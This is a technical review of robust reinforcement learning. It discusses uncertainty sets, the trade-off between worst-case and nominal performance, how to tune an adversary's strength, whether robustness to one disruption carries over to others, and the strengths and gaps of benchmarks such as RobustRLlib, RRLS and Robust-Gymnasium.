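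*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) analyses relative entropy, the measure Iyengar used for his confidence regions. Moving all the probability to an outcome with nominal probability p requires a radius of log(1/p). If the rarest possible transition has probability 0.001, a radius of about 6.9 lets the adversary choose any possible next state with certainty. The learner then only has to find out which next states are possible, so the number of samples it needs no longer depends on ε.

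| Distance measure | Radius | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | About 10 times fewer than ordinary learning |
| Chi-squared | About 1 | About 100 times more |
| Relative entropy | Below 0.0001 | About the same |
| Relative entropy | Above 6.9 | About 1,000 for each state and action, whatever the value of ε |

The table assumes γ = 0.99 and a rarest transition of 0.001. Equal radii in different measures don't mean the same thing, so the rows can't be used to rank the measures. For relative entropy between the two extremes, Wang and colleagues' upper and lower limits can differ by a factor of about 100 in this example.

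These theorems show that robustness doesn't always need more data, and they help explain why theoretical papers are so narrow. Wang and colleagues call problems with different uncertainty sets "fundamentally different" and warn that results for one may not solve another. Chi and colleagues describe finding tight bounds on the number of samples needed for broad families of sets as an open question. If each distance measure needs its own proof, even for dynamics alone, a theorist has good reason to publish one at a time. But all these results concern uncertain transition probabilities, so they don't show how much more data would be needed to handle a faulty sensor as well.

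### More protection, more caution

Adding environments to an uncertainty set cannot raise a policy's worst-case return, because the old worst case is still in the set. To maximize its worst-case return over the larger set, the policy may have to perform worse in ordinary conditions. For example, the robot with a fast and a slow gait might also be able to shuffle, which earns little reward but works equally well on any floor and with any sensor reading.

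| Gait | Nominal total | Worst total with a slippery floor | Worst total with a slippery floor and a faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Slow | 175 | 140 | 70 |
| Shuffle | 100 | 100 | 100 |

As before, the slow gait is the best choice for a designer who protects only against floor disruptions, and it gives up 25 nominal points. If the designer also protects against sensor faults, the best choice becomes the shuffle, which gives up 100. A designer who trusts the sensor would therefore do better to leave its faults out of the set of disruptions.

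Schott and colleagues show an extreme case of caution on a simulated grid with one goal and several trap squares. Ordinary value iteration finds a path to the goal, but robust value iteration with a large uncertainty set for the dynamics avoids that path altogether. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), walking robots trained for robustness adopt gaits with a lower centre of gravity, a milder form of the same caution.

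A designer can limit the caution without dropping a disruption. One option is to maximise a weighted average of the two returns:

α × nominal return + (1 − α) × worst-case return

With α = 0.3 and both disruptions in the set, the slow gait scores 101.5, the shuffle 100 and the fast gait 95. The robot therefore chooses the slow gait, which gives up 25 nominal points instead of 100 but lowers its worst-case total from 100 to 70. Reward-preserving attacks make a similar trade-off by limiting the adversary, and on the grid they let the agent reach the goal. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) traces blends of nominal and worst-case performance to work by Xu and Mannor in 2006. It also traces uncertainty sets with linked parts, which avoid excessive caution, to a 2012 paper by Mannor and colleagues.

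The drop in the guarantee follows logically, but experimental results are mixed on whether nominal performance also drops. Tan and colleagues' randomised controllers had lower average returns, while the best RARL policies beat ordinary training on two undisturbed robots. Wibowo and colleagues cite another exception, from Gu and colleagues' experiments on HalfCheetah. PPO scored 5,751 when trained with accurate rewards. With random errors added to the training rewards, it scored 6,812 or 6,351 in error-free tests, depending on the size of the training errors. Wibowo and colleagues draw no conclusion about statistical significance. One possible reason for such gains is that ordinary training rarely finds the best nominal policy, so a disruption may push the search towards a better one. Avoiding excessive caution is a good reason to keep an uncertainty set small when a problem is solved exactly,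 but a weaker reason when a neural network learns by trial and error.

### Setting the adversary's strength

Each disruption also needs a strength, measured in its own units, such as degrees for a tilt sensor, newtons for a push, or milliseconds for a delay. With five candidate strengths for each of six entry points, tuning them one at a time takes 30 training runs, while trying every combination takes 5⁶ = 15,625.

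The right strength matters because an adversary can spoil training in two ways. Schott and colleagues explain that if it is too strong, the policy can't solve the task at all and gets no feedback about how to improve. If it is too weak, the policy learns nothing useful from it. Their reward-preserving method, which varies the strength from state to state, works as follows:

1. A neural network estimates the return from the current state for a given strength of attack. It makes this estimate for a slowly updated copy of the policy, because the best possible policy is unknown.
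2. The algorithm uses these estimates to set the return that must stay achievable, with α as the chosen share of the gap.
3. It tries 40 strengths, each 25% weaker than the one before, and picks the strongest that still meets the target.
4. It draws the actual strength at random, usually below this limit but occasionally well above it, so that the network sees the full range.

Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah. They took a policy already trained with SAC and continued training it against false observations, which the attacker chose to reduce the policy's estimated return as much as possible. When the attack always had the same strength, the policy did well at that strength but poorly against much weaker or stronger attacks. Training with strengths drawn uniformly at random protected the policy against a wider range of attacks. The adaptive method with α = 0.6 did better still,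 both under attack and with true observations.

These measurements support the claim that an adversary's strength must be chosen carefully, but they come from one simulated robot, one entry point and three training runs per setting. They also show a policy specialising in one strength of disruption rather than one kind. Random strengths worked too, which suggests that designers can avoid some of the tuning. Automatic domain randomisation goes further by widening its ranges automatically. The adaptive method still needs a designer to choose α and two limits on the attack's size.

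### Testing one change at a time

A researcher who adds several disruptions at once may not be able to tell which of them caused a failure. Wibowo and colleagues illustrate this with results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark for policies that act on camera images. In its robot-arm tasks, a method called SGQN lost about 38% of its return when the background changed, and about 65% at the next level, which also had moving lights and a differently coloured arm. One can't tell from these scores how much the lights mattered and how much the arm's colour did. In their own experiments, Wibowo and colleagues therefore change one component at a time.

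Isolating one disruption at a time is a normal scientific precaution in testing. A method can still protect against many disruptions while an experiment isolates each one, as Peng and colleagues did when they retrained the pushing arm.

Testing disruptions one at a time also misses how they interact. Chen and colleagues found that combined disruptions did more damage than any one of them alone. Testing every combination of six disruptions, each either present or absent, takes 2⁶ = 64 conditions, which is a lot for a physical robot but manageable in simulation.

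### Known faults and favourable tests

A narrow method can be the right choice when one fault causes most of the failures. Tan and colleagues, for example, had good reason to concentrate on Minitaur's motors and delays. Chen and colleagues give some support for this approach from simulation. They tested two robust policies on each of two tasks, one with Hopper and one in which an arm pushes an object. Changes in the dynamics did the most damage in both. The next most harmful disruption was delay for Hopper, which lowered its score by about two-thirds, and a moved goal for the arm, which lowered its score by about a quarter. Chen and colleagues conclude that a designer has to identify which disruption is central to the task.

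Researchers are right to target changed dynamics so often if these usually do the most harm, but that ranking depends on how strong the tester makes each disruption. Both policies also came from methods that target observation errors, so those errors may have harmed them less than they would harm an ordinary policy. Knowing the dominant fault also can't explain why a researcher chose one disruption for HalfCheetah or Hopper, which exist only in simulation and have no real faults to diagnose.

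Researchers may also publish only the setting in which their method wins. Gu and colleagues make a similar claim in their remark about over-fitted test environments, but they don't measure the effect.

Wibowo and colleagues provide some evidence that researchers could make a method look good by choosing which disruption to test. They trained three ordinary algorithms on a grid, changed one component after 250 episodes, and let learning continue for another 150. They then scored each algorithm from 0 to 1 on its performance and recovery. After a change in the dynamics, DQN scored 0.84, A2C 0.45 and PPO 0.39. After a change in the observations, the order reversed, with PPO scoring 0.73, A2C 0.58 and DQN 0.53. A2C came first when the starting position changed, so each algorithm did best on at least one test. The scores average five runs that varied widely, so some of the smaller differences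 may be due to chance.

The experiment doesn't show that researchers choose tests this way. A study could test this by comparing each method's advantage in its original paper with its advantage in tests chosen by people with no stake in the result. Nie and colleagues reported poor results for the two action-robust models from 2019, which fits the explanation, but they had a stake in the result too.

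## Does protection against one disruption carry over to others?

Training against only one disruption does little harm if the protection carries over to others. For example, if a robot trained only against shoves also copes with a slippery floor, its designers lose nothing by leaving slippery floors out of training. Control engineers faced a version of this question decades ago, and one of their best-known examples is a controller that is optimal against one disruption but has almost no protection against another.

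### Optimal against noise, fragile against a wrong model

In the *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) problem, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the command, plus random noise, and the sensor readings are also noisy. The designer wants the lowest average cost, where the cost grows with the square of the state's distance from its target and the square of the command. The exact solution uses a filter to estimate the state from the readings and a fixed rule to convert the estimate into a command. No other controller has a lower average cost under that noise.

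John Doyle showed in 1978 that this optimal controller can have almost no tolerance for errors in the model. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) restates Doyle's example for a controller that acts ten times a second. The system is unstable without control. With the optimal controller, it is stable only while the real motor delivers between 98.02% and 100.07% of the strength assumed in the model, so a motor that is 0.1% too strong makes it unstable.

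A simpler system shows why noise and motor errors have different effects. Suppose a pole's tilt grows by 10% per step if nothing corrects it, and each command subtracts 2.05 times the tilt. Each step then multiplies the tilt by 1.1 − 2.05 = −0.95, so the pole swings from side to side, a little less each time. A random bump adds to the tilt but doesn't change the −0.95, so its effect dies away. A motor that is 3% too strong changes the multiplier to about −1.01, and each swing is larger than the last. (This controller is a poor one, chosen for easy arithmetic. In Doyle's example, the *best* controller is just as close to instability.)

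The problem arises because the controller has to estimate the state. The corresponding optimal controller that can measure the full state exactly has provably good tolerance.

Venkataraman and Seiler then used reinforcement learning to solve Doyle's example. Their policy had four adjustable numbers, which they improved by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points. To save time, they calculated each policy's expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from simulations. The best policy performed about 8% worse than the optimum and stayed stable for motor strengths between 96.3% and 101.1%. It was almost as fragile as the optimal controller because the reward measured only performance under noise.

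Adding more noise during training may not help. In Doyle's example, more noise in the system's motion makes the optimal controller even less tolerant. When the state moves more unpredictably, the filter gives more weight to each new reading, and the controller reacts more sharply.

The successful remedy was to multiply the commands during training by 1 + δ, where δ is a random number between −b and b, so that the policy has to work with both stronger and weaker motors. Venkataraman and Seiler tried values of b up to 0.4, and a larger b made the policy more tolerant but worsened its performance. They found the same trade-off in a simplified model of a flexible aircraft. This is domain randomisation with a single parameter, and it helps because the training variation enters at the same place as the model error.

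### Early comparisons on a balancing pole

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, compared two ordinary learning methods, PPO and SAC, with two robust ones, RARL and RAP, on a cart that balances a pole. RARL trained with an adversary that tapped the pole, and RAP with a population of adversaries that disturbed the cart's commands. After training, the researchers added random noise, sudden constant errors, brief impulses and repeating waves to the observations, the actions or the forces on the pole.

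Neither robust method was consistently better than PPO, which did best overall when a constant error suddenly appeared in the actions or observations. Adding random noise during training did not work as a substitute for an adversary. PPO and RAP usually did worse after training with noise than without it, and observation noise during training reduced their returns almost to zero.

A second set of tests shows more clearly what carried over. The table shows the average error in following the target, so lower is better. The RARL row uses the best of the four adversary strengths that Glossop and colleagues tried.

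| Training | No disruption | Noisy actions | Taps on the pole | Masses and pole length × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.2 | 0.3 | 20.1 | 17.6 |
| RAP, with noisy actions | 0.2 | 0.3 | 19.5 | 17.4 |
| RARL, with taps | 3.0 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 5.8 |

Training against taps also protected the policy against changed masses and lengths, as Pinto and colleagues had hoped when they designed RARL, but it made the error much larger when there was no disruption. RAP's training didn't carry over to taps or changed parameters. It didn't help against noisy actions either, because PPO already handled them well.

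Domain randomisation gave the broadest protection. In a separate comparison, Glossop and colleagues trained PPO on widely varying pole lengths, pole masses and cart masses. Compared with plain PPO, this reduced the error under taps from 20.6 to 1.5, although training included no taps. With noise in both observations and actions, the error fell from 2.5 to 0.3, but the 2.5 has a standard deviation of 6.0, so a few bad runs may account for most of it. Without any disruption, the error rose only from 0.18 to 0.28.

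On a harder task, in which a simulated drone followed a path, domain randomisation lost most of this advantage because the randomised policy never learned to follow the path as accurately as plain PPO did.

### A larger comparison

*RobustRLlib*, the library by Chen and colleagues, allows a much larger comparison. They trained 20 algorithms, 14 of them robust, with five random starts each. They froze every policy and ran it for 20 episodes in each test condition. The main test has 220 conditions, half for *online* methods, which learn by acting, and half for offline ones. The tasks include walking robots, robot arms, mazes and vehicles. Scores are normalised so that a random policy usually gets about 0 and an expert or a well-trained reference policy about 100.

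Chen and colleagues sorted the conditions into four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest level multiplies gravity, the body's proportions or the motors' strength by 0.9 or 1.1, and the harshest by 0.6 or 1.4. Both robust and standard methods scored lower at the harshest level than at the mildest, and the robust methods' lead fell from 10.3 points to 5.1.

A robust method's lead over standard methods depends on both the robust technique and the quality of its base algorithm, so Chen and colleagues also compared each robust method with its own base algorithm where they could. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

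| Type of robust method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the average standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
| Online, changes the training environment | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Offline, changes the data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 (4.2 to 11.1) |
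| Offline, generates possible futures from a learned model | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

The three methods in the last row have the largest lead over standard methods, but most of it comes from IQL, the strong offline algorithm they are all built on. Their gain over IQL is small and could be zero. The two online groups show clear gains by either measure. Each figure in the middle column comes from only one to three methods. The intervals reflect variation between training runs, so they don't show how the gains would change on other tasks.

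This comparison provides little evidence about carry-over between entry points. Of the 220 conditions, 212 change the physics, including the strength of the motors, and the other eight are attacks on actions. None adds sensor errors, delays or a new goal. Some of the physical changes also aren't new to the policies. On the walking robots, DR-SAC, the version of domain randomisation built on SAC, trained with multipliers between 0.9 and 1.1, so the mildest test conditions are at the ends of its training range. The shrinking lead is consistent with protection fading outside that range, although the average also includes methods that trained in other ways.

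### Which method led on which disruption

Chen and colleagues studied disruptions at separate entry points in another 44 conditions, using 22 settings on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, for both online and offline methods. The settings include noisy or deliberately falsified readings, altered commands, motors at 80% strength, pushes of 60 newtons, and delays of up to 16 milliseconds (two control steps).

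Among the online methods, ATLA-SA-PPO scored highest under both observation and action disruptions. It combines ATLA, which trains the policy against falsified readings, with the smoothness penalty and a memory. DR-SAC scored highest under changed dynamics and delays in carrying out commands. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disruption a method is designed for doesn't fully predict where it works best.

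That conclusion is correct but partly unavoidable, because none of the methods in the library targets actions or timing. The winner in those two categories had to be a method designed for something else. The library does have methods that target observations and dynamics, and one of them won in each of those categories. We would see the same pattern if protection were narrow.

The policy that scores highest under a disruption also isn't necessarily the best protected against it. Suppose one policy scores 100 undisturbed and 60 with faulty motors, while another scores 55 and 50. The first scores higher with faulty motors, even though it lost 40 points and the second lost five.

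ATLA-SA-PPO also trained for longer, about five million steps, compared with two million for PPO and RARL and one million for DR-SAC. Chen and colleagues kept ATLA's official settings, and they point out that its inventors also gave it 2.5 times as much training as plain PPO, so the older results in ATLA's favour have the same weakness. ATLA-SA-PPO can also use the last 100 steps, while PPO has no memory. One of the action tests adds a constant error to every motor, which a policy with memory could detect from its own recent movements. To isolate the adversary's effect, researchers would need to train PPO with the same memory for five million steps without an adversary, and then test it with faulty actions.

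Protection against false observations could still plausibly carry over to disrupted actions, because a policy that receives false readings in training often chooses the wrong action and then has to recover from it. A robot with a faulty motor has to make similar recoveries. If this is the explanation, the adversary should account for more of the benefit than the smoothness penalty, which only makes the policy's output less sensitive to its input.

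The rankings may also reflect the task, since they come from a single robot, Hopper, and could easily be different on another task. In the larger comparison, algorithms that reuse old data, such as SAC, generally did better on walking robots, while those that learn only from recent experience, such as PPO, did better in one of the mazes and in car racing.

### New colours, cameras and roads

Policies that act on camera images provide a clearer test because some are very good at ignoring one kind of visual change. Wibowo and colleagues re-analysed published results from the RL-ViGen benchmark, where researchers trained policies in one scene and tested them in altered ones without further training. The table shows success rates for a simulated robot hand, in per cent.

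| Method | Training scene | New colours, mild | New colours, strong | Moved camera, mild | Moved camera, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86 | 65 | 60 | 71 | 16 |
| SGQN | 89 | 62 | 32 | 73 | 51 |
| VRL3 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 61 | 22 |

PIE-G is much better than SGQN with strongly changed colours and much worse with a strongly moved camera. With mild changes, the two are almost equal, so a mild test would miss the difference. VRL3 fails completely when the colours change, yet it beats PIE-G when the camera moves far. A network can apparently learn to ignore colours while still depending on where things appear in the image. (Wibowo and colleagues estimated the training figures from published graphs, so these are approximate.)

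Another of the benchmark's tests used a different set of tasks and replaced the robot arm with another model. All seven methods lost between 75% and 84% of their training return. With only a new background, their losses had ranged from 30% to 90%. The methods that were best at ignoring the background therefore had little advantage with a different arm.

Protection against one change can fail to carry over to another, even when both belong to the same category. In a driving simulator, the SVEA method scored about 90 in training and 98 under mildly different weather and lighting, but 3.3 on roads with roundabouts, narrow lanes and tunnels. Another method, SRM, scored 92 in training, 90 in the new weather and 13 on the new roads. Wibowo and colleagues classify the weather and the roads as changes to the same component, the starting state of the environment. This is reasonable, since both are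 fixed when an episode begins, but it doesn't help predict whether a policy that handles one can handle the other.

In their own experiments, whether DQN or PPO did better depended on what changed. The experiments used a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and a target, and the agent could see only the squares around it. Partway through learning, either the obstacles began to move or everything in the agent's view shifted by one square.

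| Algorithm and change | Success before | Lowest success after | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, shifted view | 96% | 17% | 61% |
| DQN, moving obstacles | 96% | 66% | 91% |
| PPO, shifted view | 73% | 54% | 90% |
| PPO, moving obstacles | 73% | 29% | 40% |

DQN recovered well from moving obstacles and badly from a shifted view, while PPO did the reverse. But none of the algorithms had trained against a disruption, so these results can't show whether protection against one carries over to others.

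The experiment also measures recovery rather than the robustness of a fixed policy. Each success rate is an average over the previous 50 episodes, so the first episode after a change can move it by at most two percentage points. By the time the average has fallen far, the agent has had many episodes to learn from the new conditions. PPO was still improving when the change came, so some of its rise from 73% to 90% is probably ordinary learning.

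### Different changes to the same robot's body

Most robust methods target changes in dynamics, and protection can be narrow there too. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents DROCO, a method for a robot with few recordings of its own. DROCO adds plentiful recordings from a similar robot with different dynamics. For each recorded action of the second robot, several learned models predict what would have happened if the first robot had taken it. DROCO then lowers its estimate of the action's value towards the worst of these predictions.

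In one test, the first robot was HalfCheetah, and the second was a copy with a smaller range of joint movement. After training, Qiao and colleagues altered the first robot and measured how much the score fell. A mild restriction of the joints lowered DROCO's score by 19.3%, while a mild change in body shape lowered it by 42.1%. They attribute the difference to the training data, which included restricted joints but no changes in shape.

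Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Both changes were called "mild", but the shape change may have been harder to handle. The two competing methods lost more than half of their scores with restricted joints, and 62.4% and 78.9% with the new shape. DROCO therefore kept some of its advantage on a change it had never seen. A fairer test would be to train a second policy on recordings from a robot with a different shape, and check whether it loses less with the new shape than with restricted joints.

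A policy can also remain vulnerable to a type of change that was in its training data. On Hopper, Qiao and colleagues trained one of the competing methods with plentiful data from both the normal robot and a copy with restricted joints. It still lost 40.9% of its score under a medium joint restriction and 72.4% under a severe one. The method uses the restricted robot's data to improve performance on the normal robot, and its objective doesn't reward tolerance of later changes.

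### When to expect carry-over

Theory guarantees carry-over in at least one case. A robust MDP protects against every environment in its uncertainty set, whatever caused the change. Suppose a designer uses a total variation set with radius ρ, and a fault has probability α of replacing the robot's command with another. The command is unchanged with probability 1 − α, so the fault moves the next-state probabilities by at most α. If α is no larger than ρ, the faulty robot is still inside the set and the guarantee holds, provided the reward doesn't depend directly on the command. A radius of 0.05 thus covers a fault that affects one command in 20, even if the designer didn't have such faults in mind. This may partly explain why RFQI, which Panaganti and colleagues designed for uncertain dynamics, also performed well when actions were altered.

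Training against wrong commands doesn't guarantee protection against changed dynamics, because it covers only the outcomes that some command could produce on the nominal robot. Protection should therefore carry over more easily from dynamics to actions than the reverse. In the cart-pole results, training with noisy actions didn't help against taps or changed masses. This fits the prediction but is weak support for it, because the training didn't improve tolerance of noisy actions either.

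Outside these guarantees, protection is most likely to carry over when the new disruption puts the robot in situations it encountered in training and calls for the same response. A tap on the pole and a heavier pole both require stronger corrections, so training with one can help with the other. Severity also matters, because training may have included small slides but not large ones.

Protection is unlikely to carry over when the right response depends on information that the policy doesn't have or has never needed. Training with faulty motors but accurate sensors doesn't teach a policy to handle wrong readings. Peng and colleagues' pushing arm, for example, usually failed after training with varied physics but perfect sensors. Similarly, DR-SAC has no record of its past commands, so its lead on Hopper under short delays gives little reason to expect it to tolerate the longer delays under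 which plain SAC failed in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

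## What do tests in one-off environments fail to show?

Each paper that introduces a robust method usually has its own test, so it is hard to tell from the paper how far the method's protection extends. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists tests using simulated robots with altered masses and joint damping, a lunar lander with delayed commands, video games with noisy images, and a motorway merge where the other cars start in different places. If one method kept 90% of its return on the delayed lander and another kept 70% on a heavier robot, we still would not know which is better on a third task.

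Even with a single robot, a researcher must decide which disruption to test, how strong to make it, and whether the policy should train with it. The result also depends on whether they report the average or the worst case, how many training runs they include, and how thoroughly they search for damaging attacks.

### The same policies, ranked two ways

In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) trained five TD3-based algorithms on five simulated robots, with ten random starts each. They tested the policies over a regular grid that varied three physical quantities at once, such as the floor's friction and the masses of two body parts. They then calculated each policy's worst-case and average performance over the grid.

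One of the methods, M2TD3, gives its value network the physical quantities as extra inputs. An adversary searches for the values of these quantities with the lowest predicted return, and the policy trains against them. The table scales the scores in each column so that plain TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Training method | Worst case, all robots | Average, all robots | Worst case, Ant | Average, Ant |
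|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 | 0.06 | 1.65 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Plain TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy action model | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.25 | 0.44 |

M2TD3 achieves a higher worst-case return than domain randomisation but a lower average return. This is expected, since M2TD3 maximises the worst-case return and domain randomisation maximises the average. On Ant, the four-legged robot, both gaps are far too large to be due to differences between training runs.

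Across the five robots, RARL beats plain TD3 in the worst case but does worse on average. On HalfCheetah, it scores 0.13 in the worst case and −1.30 on average. Researchers could therefore use the same policies to recommend RARL over ordinary training if they reported only the worst case, or the opposite if they reported only the average.

The average also depends on the range of the test, so two papers can both report robustness to "changed dynamics" after testing very different changes. Ant's left front leg normally has a mass of 0.04, and the grid extends to 3.0, which is 75 times as heavy. If the grid is evenly spaced, its average leg is about 38 times as heavy as the normal one. On Hopper, the listed torso masses run from 0.1 to 3.0, but the standard torso has a mass of 3.53, so the grid leaves out the standard robot. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' harshest walking tests changed a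 physical quantity by only 40%.

The methods also trained under different conditions. Domain randomisation and M2TD3 trained on the ranges used in the test, while plain TD3 trained only on the standard robot. The noisy action model, one of Tessler and colleagues' two methods, trained against altered commands. Its low scores are evidence that this training does not carry over to extreme masses, but they don't measure how well the method handles a faulty motor.

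### Too few runs and weak attacks

Some of the differences in *RRLS* could be due to chance. In the worst case on Humanoid Standup, where a robot has to get up from the floor, M2TD3 scored 1.0 with a spread of 3.32 between runs, and domain randomisation scored 0.04 with a spread of 4.1. If these spreads are standard deviations, each method would need about 120 training runs for a gap of this size to reach two standard errors. Zouitine and colleagues used ten and acknowledge that the variation often rules out firm conclusions. For most of their experiments, Gu and colleagues used three runs, and Chen and colleagues used five.

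When the disruption is deliberate, the test result also depends on how effective the attack is. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary PPO policy for Ant would have looked robust if they had tested it only with random sensor noise and not with a trained adversary.

Testing each policy against its own adversary doesn't solve this problem. On HalfCheetah, RARL scored −74 against the adversary it trained with, and the noisy action model scored 10,990 against its own. Zouitine and colleagues warn against ranking the methods by these scores because the two adversaries had different powers. A policy can also score well because its adversary learned badly.

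### What the shared benchmarks cover

Since 2020, several groups have released shared tests, starting with the Real-World RL suite from Dulac-Arnold and colleagues. According to Chen and colleagues, it tests practical difficulties such as delay, separately and together. *RRLS* provides six simulated robots with set ranges for masses and friction, and a second set of tests with pushes like those in RARL. A quantity such as friction keeps one value throughout a test, which avoids the excessive pessimism of rectangular uncertainty sets.

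*ODRL* (2024) is a benchmark for policies that learn in one environment and must work in another with different dynamics. Data from either environment can be fixed recordings or live interaction. No existing method did best on every kind of dynamics change, so the ranking of methods can change even when every disruption enters at the same point. The benchmark mainly transfers policies between simulators, and according to the paper, several changes may occur together in the real world.

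*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tests attacks that alter a policy's observations, along with defences that work without retraining the policy. The simplest attack moves each reading by a small amount ε in the direction that most increases the policy's loss. One defence, temporal smoothing, replaces the current observation with the average of the last three. Across 192 combinations of attack and defence on a lunar lander and a motorway task, smoothing consistently did well, but some common defences did more damage than the attacks.

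Another of the defences, for example, rounds each reading to one of 16 levels. If a reading ranges from −1 to 1, the levels are about 0.13 apart, so rounding can change it by up to 0.067. That is more than the strongest attack in the paper's usage example, which has an ε of 0.05.

Smoothing succeeded in these tests, but they don't measure how well it would withstand an attacker who adapts to it. The attack software takes the observation and the policy as inputs, but not the defence. Adding 0.06 to one reading changes the average of three by only 0.02, but an attacker who knew about the smoothing could add 0.06 to three readings in a row and change the average by the full 0.06.

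As a compromise between average and worst-case scores, *RoAd-RL* also offers *conditional value at risk*, which is the average return over a chosen share of the worst episodes. If a policy earns 100 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth, its overall average is 90 but its average over the worst tenth is 0.

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues compare these benchmarks with their own library, RobustRLlib. The second column shows how many of four parts of the problem each benchmark disrupts: observations, actions, dynamics, and rewards or costs.

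| Benchmark | Parts disrupted | Delay | Changed scene or goal | Several disruptions at once | Robust algorithms tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-World RL suite (2020) | 3 | Yes | No | Yes | 0 |
| *RRLS* (2024) | 2 | No | No | Partly | 4 |
| *ODRL* (2024) | 1 | No | No | No | 0 |
| Robust-Gymnasium (2025) | 4 | No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| *RoAd-RL* (2026) | 1 | No | No | No | 0 |
| RobustRLlib (2026) | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 17 |

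The table is a convenient guide, but Chen and colleagues are comparing their own library with its rivals, and they chose columns in which theirs does best. A count of tasks would have put Robust-Gymnasium first, with more than 60 against 14 in RobustRLlib. *RoAd-RL* gets a zero for robust algorithms although it tests seven defences, because the count covers only robust learning algorithms. The table has no column for the number of training runs or for tests on a physical robot.

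A shared benchmark makes results comparable only if researchers use it. An updated version of the 2024 survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes both RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium as young libraries with limited adoption.

### Robust-Gymnasium in detail

Gu and colleagues' suite, Robust-Gymnasium, has the widest range of tasks. The paper describes more than 60, from simple walkers, mazes and robot arms to a humanoid with two dexterous hands, along with tasks with safety limits or several cooperating agents. Its online documentation now gives a figure of at least 170, though some tasks don't support every disruption.

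A user chooses a task, then where the disruption enters the loop, and then one of four *modes*:

- *Random disturbance* adds noise from a bell curve or a uniform range to observations, rewards, actions or the environment.
- *Adversarial disturbance* lets an algorithm choose the change in order to lower the agent's performance, at any of the same points.
- *Internal dynamic shift* alters the robot itself, for example by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5.
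- *External disturbance* alters the surroundings, for example by changing the wind, moving a table, or adding a second robot arm that gets in the way.

Disruptions can occur at every step, at intervals or once per episode, and users can combine them.

Tests also follow one of two protocols. In the *in-training* protocol, the disruption is present during both training and testing, so the test measures whether an agent can learn despite a known problem. In the *post-training* protocol, the disruption appears only during testing, so the test measures whether a finished policy can cope with a surprise. The sim-to-real gap usually involves both kinds of problem, because designers anticipate some faults and miss others. A high in-training score is no evidence that the policy can handle the faults they missed.

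Gu and colleagues found that the performance of PPO and SAC fell quickly as random noise increased, especially in the post-training protocol. In a task where two agents jointly control HalfCheetah, disrupting both did more harm than disrupting part of the system. On Ant, PPO's performance also fell more when attacks came every 50 steps than when they came every 100.

One experiment used a large language model as the adversary. At each attack, it received the robot's current readings and the latest rewards, and returned altered readings. This lowered PPO's score on Ant more than random noise did. Both kinds of disturbance ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so the random noise amounted to a constant error of 0.5 plus a random part. The language model had no access to the policy's network and was instructed to revise the readings only slightly. The experiment did not compare the language model with a trained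 adversary such as Zhang and colleagues'.

The results for robust methods cover much less than the suite does. Gu and colleagues tested four of these methods, all under changes to the environment and with the in-training protocol. OMPO, a method for changing dynamics, did significantly worse when gravity and wind varied on Ant and when Hopper's body changed shape. The other three, RSC, ATLA and DBC, were tested on opening a door or lifting an object. The door task varied the door's distance and handle height together, and the lifting task varied the object's position and colour together. RSC gave the steadiest rewards.

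None of the four faced false observations or altered actions. ATLA is designed to withstand false observations, so we can't tell from its result here whether it does that. The test favoured RSC, because RSC is meant to stop a policy relying on features that merely vary together. Laixi Shi and Yuejie Chi helped to develop both the suite and RSC, and Shangding Gu helped to develop both the suite and PCRPO, the better of the two methods with safety limits. These connections don't make the results wrong, but researchers can still test a method where it is strongest, even on a shared benchmark.

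### Equal noise, unequal disturbance

The clearest numbers from Robust-Gymnasium, which Wibowo and colleagues collect in a table, are for PPO on HalfCheetah. The policy trained without noise and was then tested with zero-mean random errors added to either its observations or its actions.

| Noise in the test | Standard deviation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5,751 |
| Observations | 0.10 | 901 |
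| Observations | 0.15 | 616 |
| Actions | 0.10 | 3,790 |
| Actions | 0.15 | 3,072 |

At a standard deviation of 0.10, observation noise reduces PPO's return by 84% and action noise reduces it by 34%. As Wibowo and colleagues point out, equal standard deviations don't necessarily mean equally strong disturbances, so we can't conclude that PPO is more vulnerable to bad sensors than to bad motors.

HalfCheetah's commands range from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.10 is a tenth of the maximum torque. Its observations include joint angles in radians, where an error of 0.10 is nearly six degrees, and speeds, where it may be tiny. The robot's inertia smooths out brief torque errors, but a small observation error can change all six commands at once if the network is sensitive to it.

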